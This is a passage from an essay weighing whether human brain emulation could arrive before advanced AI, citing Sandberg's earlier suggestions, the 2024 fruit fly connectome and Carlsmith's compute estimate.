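Sandberg's other suggestion, developing brain emulation first, looks less promising than it did in 2010. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram does not record everything that determines how the cells behave. AI has advanced much faster, so emulation is unlikely to arrive first unless progress in AI stalls or governments hold it back for decades. As Sandberg warned, emulation could also face its own software limit if neuroscientists stopped making progress. Sandberg also hoped that studying the brain would lead to ordinary AI while hardware was still scarce, but it is too late for that if Carlsmith's central estimate is right.
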